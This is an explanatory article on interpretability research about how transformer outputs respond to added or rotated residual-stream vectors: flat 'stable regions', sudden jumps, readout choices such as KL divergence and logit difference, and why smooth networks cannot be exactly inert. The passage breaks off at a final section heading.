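# How transformer outputs respond to changes in the residual stream: flat regions, thresholds and saturation

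## What happens when a vector is added inside a transformer?

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The lists of numbers inside the network are called activations. Anyone with the model's weights can pause the computation partway, change an activation, and run the remaining layers on the altered numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, use these changes, called perturbations, to find the parts of a model that matter for a given answer. Others use them to steer a model's behaviour without retraining it.

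Many of these methods assume that doubling the size of the added vector roughly doubles its effect. Measurements often show that as the vector grows, the output barely changes at first and then changes abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) calls the flat parts "stable regions". Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with up to about 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well it applies to the largest commercial systems.

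### The residual stream and the blocks

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It ranges from a few hundred dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what they find there.

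The layers come in blocks of two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mix of what their streams hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each token separately, with a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function on each resulting number, and a second matrix multiplication. Both parts work on a normalised copy of the stream and add their result to the original. With h for the stream and LN for the normalisation, one block computes

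h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

and h″ goes on to the next block.

Two kinds of normalisation are common. LayerNorm, in the notation of Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, is

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the centring and kept the rescaling:

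RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

and g again learned. Multiply x by ten and RMS(x) also grows tenfold, so the result stays the same; LayerNorm has the same property. A block therefore responds to the direction of the stream and ignores its length. Length still counts in one respect. The block adds its output to the stream itself, without normalising the stream first, so the longer the stream is, the less a given addition turns it.

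Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis because, up to a scaling factor, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a perturbation experiment has to include normalisation because adding a vector can change the scaling factor. The length of the residual stream vector also differs a good deal between models. Kan and colleagues show that activations can grow exponentially with depth when only the input of each part is normalised, which is the usual design. OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise each part's output, which keeps the growth linear.

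After the last block the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix W. This gives one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit. The softmax function turns logits y into probabilities:

p(z) = exp(y_z) / Σ exp(y_z′)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 1 to all of them changes nothing. The exponential makes probability an uneven yardstick. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

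### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the chosen activation helps carry information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information is. Perturbation experiments overwrite activations in the same way, but they insert an activation that the experimenter has constructed rather than one the model produced on real text.

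Steering constructs it by addition:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The most common choice for v is a contrastive direction, which is the difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used at least 30 matched pairs per concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, had a model write 500 responses that show a trait and compared them with 500 that do not. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains that steering is appealing because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged. But on some inputs, a vector that helps on average does nothing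 or has the opposite of the intended effect.

The block equations show where the added vector goes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

y(α) = W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so αv reaches the end of the network unchanged and shifts the logits directly. R(α) is the total that the later blocks add to the stream after αv is added. The output moves less than it would from αv's direct effect alone if the later blocks add something that opposes αv, and more if they amplify it. The division inside each normalisation, the softmax that sets the attention weights, and the nonlinear function in each MLP keep R(α) from being simply proportional to α.

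### Feature directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature direction is a direction in activation space that the model uses to represent a concept. Experimenters can't identify these directions directly, so they work with candidates, such as contrastive directions.

Superposition means representing more features than the residual stream has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three concepts in a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a push along one also moves the others. In a large model the overlaps are slight but very numerous. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a contrastive direction from a limited set of prompts may also pick up other factors that happen to occur together with the concept.

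A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reports a dictionary of 13 million features for one of the company's Claude models and guesses that at least a hundred times as many are missing.

### Two claims that share the word "linear"

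The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that use the term up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. It distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong version. Olah's version emphasizes whether features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. All of these versions are about how activations encode the input.

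The other claim is about what the rest of the network does when someone changes an activation. Let f be the computation from the activation h to whatever the experimenter measures. The claim is that

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian of f at h, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Doubling α doubles the predicted effect. The neglected terms grow with the square of the push, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes for steering formulas of this type. The formula holds for any smooth function when α is small enough, so saying that it holds is informative only if the range of α is given. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the error was about 5% at strengths below 0.1 for a push into the next layer. That result covers one layer, while a push near the bottom of a model passes through dozens.

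A transformer can represent a concept as a direction and still respond nonlinearly when a vector is added along it. For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, v·h − 1), where v is a unit vector along the concept and v·h = 0 at the start. Adding αv has no effect until α reaches 1, after which the output rises one for one. The Jacobian at the starting point is zero, so the linear approximation predicts no effect at any strength. Conversely, adding a random direction that represents no concept can have an exactly proportional effect over a short range.

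Papers often conflate the claim that concepts are directions with the claim that outputs change in proportion to the strength of an added vector. Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that use the representation hypothesis to justify linear tools such as steering vectors. One formal version of the hypothesis includes the claim that adding a vector can modify a concept, but it doesn't specify how much the concept changes at a given strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) combines three claims about linearity: simple classifiers can extract a concept from activations, vector arithmetic can steer the model, and activations are sums of directions. In its steering experiments, the effects were roughly proportional to strength between −1 and 1 and tapered off outside that range. Flat stretches and sudden jumps are evidence against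 a proportional response, but a concept could still be a direction.

### Adding and rotating

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same value of α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because the length of the residual stream activation varies with depth and between model families. The paper therefore states α as a fraction of that length, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

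Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim go further and hold the length fixed. Write a for the activation and ‖a‖ for its length. Take the direction of interest, remove the part that lies along a, and rescale what remains to a unit vector d. The norm-preserving perturbation by an angle θ is then

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

which turns a toward d without stretching it.

Rotating an activation by θ = 40° moves it by 2 sin 20° = 0.68 of its length. Reaching the same angle by adding a multiple of d takes a vector tan 40° = 0.84 times as long as the activation, and leaves the activation about 1.3 times as long as before. Both results point in the same direction, and normalisation discards length, so the next block computes exactly the same output in both cases. Adding that output to the stream turns it less in the additive case, because the stream is longer.

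For small rotations, it hardly matters whether the activation's length is kept fixed or the added vector is orthogonal to the activation. A 10° rotation takes a vector 0.174 times the activation's length in the first case and 0.176 times in the second. At 60°, the sizes are 1 and 1.73. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as the activation, the top of the 0-to-1 scale, rotates it by 45°. If a steering vector lies partly along the activation, that part lengthens or shortens the activation instead of rotating it.

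### Response curves and readouts

A response curve plots the size of the change in a measured quantity, the readout, against the size of the perturbation. In their standard set-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, at the last token of a five-token prompt. They measure the change at the second-to-last layer and take the median over 30 prompts. Other researchers measure the change in the logits or in the generated text. The same perturbation can produce quite different curves depending on the readout. The last column of the table gives the shape to expect if the late activations and the logits changed in exact proportion to the perturbation.

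| Readout | What the experimenter computes | Curve under an exactly proportional response |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | Length of the difference between the late-layer activations with and without the push | Straight line from zero |
| Logit difference | Logit of one answer minus logit of another | Straight line |
| KL divergence | Σ p ln(p/q) over all tokens, with p the probabilities before the push and q those after | Parabola near zero |
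| Probability of a token | Softmax of the logits | Often a rise and then a fall |
| Generated text | Share of sampled continuations that show the concept | Roughly S-shaped |

The lower three rows matter when looking for flat regions. KL divergence starts flat even when the logits move steadily, because for small pushes it grows with the square of the change in the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved the matching result for cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, in a simplified model whose logits are exactly proportional to α. In that model, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, while the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve. The softmax alone can therefore make a probability start flat, rise quickly and level off, with no threshold anywhere inside the network.

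Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. But a push that only damages the model can also shift the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit. The choice of readout changes conclusions in practice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a ratio for how much the last token of a sentence's subject stood out in a patching experiment on GPT-2 XL. The ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.

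Generated text is the readout closest to what users of steering care about, but it is also the coarsest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. They point out that a concept's tokens can become steadily more probable but remain too rare to appear in the samples, so the curve for concept presence stays flat while the logits are already changing.

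## What do the response curves look like?

Most research on flat regions builds on a July 2024 experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel, reported in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They gave ten-token snippets of web text to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 768 numbers in each residual stream vector. They changed the stream between the first and second blocks, at the last token only, and let the remaining layers run. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and changed next-token probabilities.

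Heimersheim and Mendel started some perturbations from a real activation, which the model had produced on a snippet, and others from a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The covariance matters because pushes along directions spread evenly over all possible directions had much less effect than pushes along covariance-matched ones. From each starting point, they rotated the vector in random directions from 0° to 180°, keeping its length fixed.

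Starting from real activations, the KL divergence barely moved until the rotation reached about 40°. Starting from random vectors, it began to rise immediately.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations at this point in GPT-2 small have a typical length of about 56, so a 40° rotation moves them by about 38. The average distance between two randomly chosen real activations was about 40. A push in a random direction can therefore move an activation almost as far away as the activation of an unrelated text, and the prediction hardly changes.

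Part of the flat start comes from measuring the output with KL divergence, which starts flat even when the logits move steadily. Giglemiani and colleagues still got a step-shaped curve when they perturbed activations just before the unembedding, where no later layer can dampen the change. But the choice of measure doesn't explain why the curves from real and random starting points differ. That difference disappeared when Heimersheim and Mendel moved the perturbation from the second layer to the twelfth, so it seems to arise in the layers between.

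When the response is measured as L2 distance after the last layer, the curve starts with a gentle slope that varies from prompt to prompt. Giglemiani and colleagues moved from one real activation to another in 100 equal steps. On average, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value until step 30, and the curve was steepest at step 52. With KL divergence, it was steepest at step 56. "Plateau" is therefore a slight exaggeration for L2 curves, because the last-layer activations change in proportion to a small perturbation, though much less than they change over an equal distance in the middle of the path.

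### From one text to another

In September 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the experiment to OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Instead of pushing in random directions, they moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts, p_A and p_B. Let A and B be the residual stream vectors after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt. Let F(X) be the vector that comes out of the last layer, before the unembedding, when the model runs on p_A with X in place of A. They measured

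d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

at 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. They then plotted d(α)/d(1), so that every curve runs from 0 to 1.

Their example prompts differ only in the last word. The top prediction of Qwen2-0.5B is "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very", and "a" if the last word is "in" instead of "very". On the path between the activations for these two prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Two other pairs with different continuations gave the same shape. The difference between the logits of the two top predictions followed a similar course, so the jump also appears in the model's predictions.

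Pairs of prompts that Janiak and colleagues considered similar gave nearly straight lines. One pair was "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Another pair ended in "breathtaking" and "spectacular".

They interpret the jump as a crossing from one stable region to another, and the straight line as a path that stays inside one region. The jump is good evidence for a boundary, but the straight line is much weaker evidence for a shared region. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1, which hides how far apart the two outputs were. Any smooth function also looks straight over a short enough path, so two nearby activations will give a straight line whether or not there is a stable region around them.

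Which pairs count as similar is also debatable. For example, a pair ending in "her" and "him" is on the dissimilar list, while a pair ending in "of" and "in" is on the similar one. In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for the two lists differed less. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

For a larger test, they sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a collection of English books and recorded the maximum slope of each curve. The average slope is always 1, because d(α)/d(1) rises by 1 over a path of length 1. A straight line therefore has a maximum slope of 1. At a slope of 10, the whole change would take a tenth of the path.

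In Qwen2-0.5B, the prompt pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token. In one such pair, the prompts ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the". The pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. Janiak and colleagues take this as support for the view that stable regions follow differences in meaning. It also fits a simpler explanation. After only one layer, the stream at the last token probably still consists largely of that token's own embedding, so two prompts with the same last token start close together and the path between them is short. Pairs with different last words and similar meanings would distinguish the two explanations, but the evidence on those comes from a few hand-picked examples.

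Unrelated prompts also make the end of the path harder to interpret. When the prompts differ only in the last word, setting α = 1 reproduces the run on p_B exactly. When they are unrelated, setting α = 1 combines the last-token activation of p_B with the nine earlier tokens of p_A, so a flat stretch there shows how the model responds around a combination that neither prompt produces.

### Training and model size

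Randomly initialised models gave curves close to a straight line. They have the same normalisation, softmax and nonlinear functions as trained models, so the flat–jump–flat shape must come from the trained weights, not from the architecture alone.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the 1,000-pair experiment on OLMo checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The curves grew sharper during training, but this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Among fully trained models, the larger ones had a higher median maximum slope in both families.

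Larger models can differ from smaller ones in several ways, including depth. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the perturbation and the readout, so depth may explain part of the difference between the two OLMo models. It can't explain a difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28 layers.

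A sharper median curve could mean three things. The model may have developed more regions, so that more of the 1,000 paths cross a boundary. The boundaries may have become narrower. Or the jumps may have moved toward the same value of α, which would sharpen the median curve even if no individual curve became steeper. The maximum slope rules out the last explanation as the sole cause, because it is measured on each curve separately and does not depend on where the jump occurs.

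To look for narrower boundaries, Janiak and colleagues mapped a plane through three real activations A, B and C in OLMo-7B. They constructed activations

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

where P is the point on the line through A and B that is closest to C, and α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25. They coloured each point by how close the model's output was to the outputs for A (red), B (green) and C (blue). Before training, the map shows a smooth blend of colours. As training proceeds, patches of solid colour appear, and the borders between them narrow. This is good evidence that boundaries sharpen, at least in that plane. It doesn't rule out that the number of regions grows as well.

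### Activations that no text produced

Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their contrast between real and random activations might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike any it normally produces. Adding up latents, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, can make more realistic artificial activations. Giglemiani and colleagues found that real activations in GPT-2 small use about 21 latents on average. The strongest accounts for about 49% of the total and the next for about 10%.

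They built artificial activations in two main ways. The simpler method started from a real activation and replaced each of its latents with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. The more careful method also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They then pushed 1,000 activations of each kind toward random vectors and recorded the size of the push at which the resulting change after the last layer exceeded an L2 distance of 20.

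Real activations withstood the largest pushes. Activations from the simpler recipe withstood the smallest, and those from the more careful recipe did about as well as random vectors. The autoencoder's inaccuracy did not cause this difference, since its reconstructions of real activations kept their plateaus. Choosing plausible latents at plausible strengths was not enough, because the artificial activations still lacked the right combination.

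A single threshold of 20 measures how robust an activation is but gives little information about the shape of its curve. An activation whose response rises slowly in a straight line would cross the threshold late, and so would one whose response stays flat and then jumps. So the result shows that plateaus around artificial activations are weaker, but it doesn't show that they are absent. Artificial activations resembled real ones more closely when used as targets. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real activations toward them, the steepest point came at step 43 for targets made with the careful recipe, compared with 41 for real targets and 52 for random ones.

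Newer work on larger models complicates the contrast between real and random activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They rotated activations through a full circle at fixed length, passed them through a few layers, and measured the output's speed, meaning how far it moves per degree of rotation. Low speed corresponds to a flat part of the response curve. Speed was low around real activations and peaked about 90° away on either side.

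Artificial activations also sat in stretches of low speed, and the speed at the activation itself did not distinguish them from real ones. The difference appeared on circles that passed through two activations. Between two real activations there was a peak in speed, which corresponds to the jump in Janiak and colleagues' curves. Between two artificial ones there was generally none. The height of the peak separated real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real pair scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one.)

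So the 2024 finding that random activations have no flat stretch around them does not seem to hold everywhere. Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed early activations in GPT-2 small and measured the effect at the end of the network, whereas Finlayson and colleagues measured speed over short runs of layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. It is unclear whether the difference in model or in method explains the conflicting results. Both studies found that models respond differently to real activations than to random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

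### The Gemma exception and later replications

Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". Yet Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, and Heimersheim is an author of both papers. The main set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Janiak and colleagues | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|
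| Place of the perturbation | After the first layer | Layer 2 |
| Path | Straight line to another real activation | Rotation toward a chosen direction, length fixed |
| Readout | L2 distance after the last layer, divided by its value at the end of the path | L2 distance at the second-to-last layer |
| Texts | Ten-token passages from books | Five-token snippets of web text |
| Curves shown | Median over 1,000 pairs | Median over 30 prompts |

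The readout is the most likely explanation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid the last layer because activations there behave atypically. If Gemma's last layer changes distances a lot, it could hide a plateau that is visible one layer earlier. Their conclusions also held for the KL divergence of the output probabilities, which depend on the last layer. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because KL divergence starts flat anyway.

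Keeping the length fixed probably matters less, because their conclusions about which directions have the most effect did not change when they added vectors without correcting the length. Neither paper runs the other's experiment on the same Gemma model, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. A direct test would be to interpolate between pairs of prompts in Gemma-2-9B and read the result at each of the last two layers.

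Small changes to real activations have little effect on the output in many models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report this for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups, since Heimersheim is an author of every study in this section except that of Finlayson and colleagues. Their study is therefore the most independent check, and it supports both the low sensitivity around real activations and the jump between them. Neither of the 2026 studies tests how the curves change with training or model size, so the evidence on those questions still comes from the OLMo and Qwen2 experiments. Janiak and colleagues call those experiments preliminary in their workshop abstract, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024).

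The 40° figure is for random directions in GPT-2 small. It shouldn't be treated as a general constant, because the size of the flat region depends on the direction. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating the activation by only 20° toward a contrastive direction for gender changed the generated text.

Most of these curves come from perturbations in the first two layers, at the last token of a text five to ten tokens long. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that their results about directions also held for perturbations at layers 5, 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at other token positions, and for text from Wikipedia and source code. Steering usually adds its vector at every token of the prompt and response. Perturbing one token is a much smaller intervention, because attention at that token can still draw on the unaltered activations of all earlier tokens.

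## What does it mean to call a region causally inert?

To claim that a push leaves the output unchanged, an experimenter has to decide which output to look at, how to measure a change in it, and how small a change counts as none. Let h be the residual stream vector at the chosen layer and token, f the computation from that vector to the readout, D a measure of the difference between two readouts, and ε a tolerance. The causally inert region around h is the set of perturbations

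{δ : D(f(h + δ), f(h)) ≤ ε}

The inert region depends on the input, the readout, the measure D and the tolerance. It also depends on the other tokens in the prompt, because later layers read from their residual streams. The same δ can be inert at the end of one sentence and have a large effect at the end of another.

Researchers mostly use other terms for causally inert regions. "Plateau" describes the shape of a response curve around one activation. "Stable region" describes a set of activations that lead to nearly the same output, and Giglemiani and colleagues treat the two terms as names for the same phenomenon. "Suppression region" implies that the output stays nearly the same because later layers remove the push. The formula doesn't specify a cause.

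A tolerance alone does not divide activation space into separate regions. If A and B give outputs within ε of each other, and so do B and C, then A and C can still differ by up to 2ε, and a long chain of such steps can connect activations with very different outputs. Separate regions exist only if the output changes by much more than ε across a narrow boundary, as Janiak and colleagues saw between prompts with different continuations. The set of perturbations within tolerance can also contain distant ones that give a similar output, such as one that turns h into the activation of a paraphrase. Researchers usually use "region" to mean only the part of this set connected to δ = 0.

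The tolerances in published work can be large. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare directions in pairs and set the tolerance for each pair at half the largest response that the weaker direction reaches on its own. For a wealth and a gender direction in Gemma-2-9B, this gave an L2 distance of about 139. The output can therefore move almost half as far as the weaker direction ever moves it and still count as inside the plateau. They first tried one tolerance for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it at tiny angles.

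Varying ε helps distinguish a plateau from a weak but steady response. Halving ε halves the extent of the region if the response is proportional, but barely changes it if the curve has a sharp boundary.

### How a proportional response can look flat

Suppose a push of strength α raises one token's logit steadily, from 6 below the combined alternatives at α = 0 to level with them at α = 6. Nothing in this system has a threshold. The token's probability is

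p = σ(−6 + α), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

| α | Logit relative to the alternatives | Probability | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.1 |

The push is inert up to α ≈ 3.1 with a tolerance of 0.05 on the probability, up to just under 2 with a tolerance of 0.01 on the KL divergence, and up to 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.5 on the logit. Sampling makes the flat part look even longer. At α = 2, there is a 56% chance that the steered token never appears in 32 samples of the next token, although its odds have risen more than sevenfold.

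The flat start of KL divergence doesn't depend on the token being rare. Let the push shift the logits by αw, where w has one entry per token in the vocabulary. Each probability p changes to q = p·e^(αw)/E[e^(αw)], where E is the average over the vocabulary weighted by the original probabilities. Substituting this into Σ p ln(p/q) gives

KL = ln E[e^(αw)] − α E[w] = ½α² Var(w) + smaller terms

with the variance weighted in the same way. The terms proportional to α cancel, which is why every KL curve starts with a slope of zero. Plotting √(2·KL) instead removes this artefact. If the logits move in proportion to α, that curve starts as a straight line with a slope equal to the standard deviation of w.

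The variance also depends on how confident the model is. Take two tokens and a push that raises one logit by α and lowers the other by α. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the variance is 1. If it gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the variance is 0.004, so the same small shift in the logits produces a KL divergence 250 times smaller. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied loops in which a model receives the average embedding of its own predicted next tokens as its next input. The sensitivity of the next input to the logits shrinks in the same way. When one token leads by a logit gap Δ, this sensitivity falls off like e^(−Δ/T)/T as the sampling temperature T goes to zero. Differences in KL plateaus between prompts therefore partly reflect how confident the model was on each prompt.

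Neither effect can explain the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found in L2 distance after the last layer, because the softmax comes later.

### Why the tolerance cannot be zero

In most current models, adding a vector v at strength α to the residual stream never has exactly zero effect over a range of α and then a nonzero effect beyond it. The activation functions in these models' MLPs, GELU and SiLU, are real-analytic, which means that a power series reproduces them exactly near every point. So are the softmax and the normalisation steps, provided the normalisation includes a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, which Jones uses to show that the feedback loop of Qwen2.5 is a real-analytic map. For the same reason, the logits and probabilities of these models are real-analytic functions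 of α, and a real-analytic function that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere.

Suppose such a function is constant on some interval. All its derivatives are zero inside the interval and, by continuity, at its endpoints. The power series around an endpoint then has only a constant term, so the function stays constant a little way beyond the endpoint. The same argument applies wherever the flat stretch might end, so the function is constant on the whole line. This kind of network therefore can't produce a curve that is exactly flat and then rises, and the part of such a curve that looks flat must have a slight slope or curvature.

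The constant in the normalisation determines whether the plateaus are exactly flat. Let h = v, so that h + αv = (1 + α)v. Without the constant, dividing by the length gives the same unit vector for every α above −1 and the opposite vector for every α below −1, so the result is flat on each side and jumps at α = −1. With the constant, the plateaus have a tiny slope and the jump becomes a steep but continuous change.

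Networks built from ReLUs, which compute max(0, x), escape the argument because a ReLU is exactly zero for all negative inputs. Silent neurons are not enough to make a push inert, since αv itself stays in the residual stream. Later neurons have to cancel it. Let x be the size of the push along a unit vector v, and let an MLP add

−max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1) + 1

along the same vector. The sum of the push and this correction is exactly 0 for every x between −1 and 1. Above 1 it is x − 1, and below −1 it is x + 1. With GELU in place of ReLU, the cancellation leaves a small remainder that varies with x.

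Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, which produces exactly flat regions in any network. If the top token leads by Δ, a push that moves every logit by less than Δ/2 cannot change the choice. The probabilities can still keep changing while the chosen token stays the same. In one of Jones's feedback loops, the seven most likely tokens stayed the same and in the same order for 2,000 steps, while the probability of one of them varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without ever repeating.

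Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many MLPs. Their output can jump where the choice of MLPs changes, so the argument applies only where that choice stays the same. Rounding is another exception. In bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, adding less than about 0.2% to a number leaves the stored value unchanged.

### Null spaces, polytopes and directions that never matter

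The null space of the Jacobian contains the directions in which the readout has zero slope at the starting point. This only describes infinitesimal pushes, so being in the null space neither implies nor follows from being inert at a given push size. For example, x² has zero slope at x = 0 but exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 once x passes 0.1, while 0.01x has a nonzero slope everywhere but stays within that tolerance until x = 1. If the readout is KL divergence from the original output, the Jacobian at the starting point is zero for every model and prompt, so the null space is the whole activation space, even if the model responds strongly to larger pushes.

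Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a notion that covers pushes of finite size. For a function ψ and a set X of activations, their behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

This is the inert region with ε = 0, for all activations in X at once. A vector is in it if, for example, it lies in the null space of every weight matrix that reads the stream from that point on. Lying in the null space of one matrix is not enough, because the vector stays in the stream and later layers can still read it. By the argument above, if adding any multiple of v up to some size leaves a smooth network's output exactly unchanged, then adding any larger multiple does too.

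Grant and colleagues also describe an idealised case in which the later layers depend only on the sign of a variable. A change of any size to that variable then has no effect on the output unless it crosses the boundary at zero and flips the sign. A smooth network can only approximate this behaviour.

Later layers can ignore an added vector or remove it, and experiments can distinguish the two. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the residual stream and measured how much of it remained along its original direction at each later layer. If the layers had ignored the vector, that amount would have stayed constant. It decayed roughly exponentially, which is evidence that later layers cancel the vector. The perturbed and unperturbed streams also became more similar in direction, but this is weaker evidence. The stream usually grows with depth, so a fixed addition would make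 up a shrinking share of it even if no layer removed it.

A polytope is a region of activation space whose points all share one pattern of on and off neurons in a ReLU network. Within it, the network's output is Ax + b, with a fixed matrix A and vector b. This output usually varies with x, so a polytope can lie on the steepest part of a response curve.

To compare polytopes with stable regions, Janiak and colleagues looked at the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B. Gates scale the other values inside the MLP, and a gate changing sign is roughly equivalent to a ReLU switching on or off. They moved between the activations of two prompts and counted the gates whose sign differed between the start and end of the path. Typically, the path crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates changed sign. They call this count a weak lower bound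 on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it leaves out gates that switched and switched back, and gates in the other 23 layers.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. This is probably right, but their count of gate switches doesn't show where along the path the switches occur. The last layer's gates depend on the stream that enters that layer, which probably moves little while the output is flat, so most of the gates may switch during the jump. In that case the count mainly shows that a boundary is many polytopes wide, and is weak evidence of how many polytopes fit inside a region. Counting switches at every step of the path, and in the early layers, would show how many occur inside a region. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence on the size of the regions as indirect.

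An added vector v is very unlikely to be inert at every strength α, so calling a region inert does not imply that the model never uses the direction. As α grows, h + αv points closer to v, and normalisation discards the length, so the next block receives almost the same input whatever h was. For the direction to stay inert, the model would have to give the same prediction with almost no information from the stream at that token. Soon after the first layer, the last token's stream is the only place that holds the last word, because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If steering fails at one strength, that shows only that the inert region extends at least that far in that direction.

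### Inert in one context, active in another

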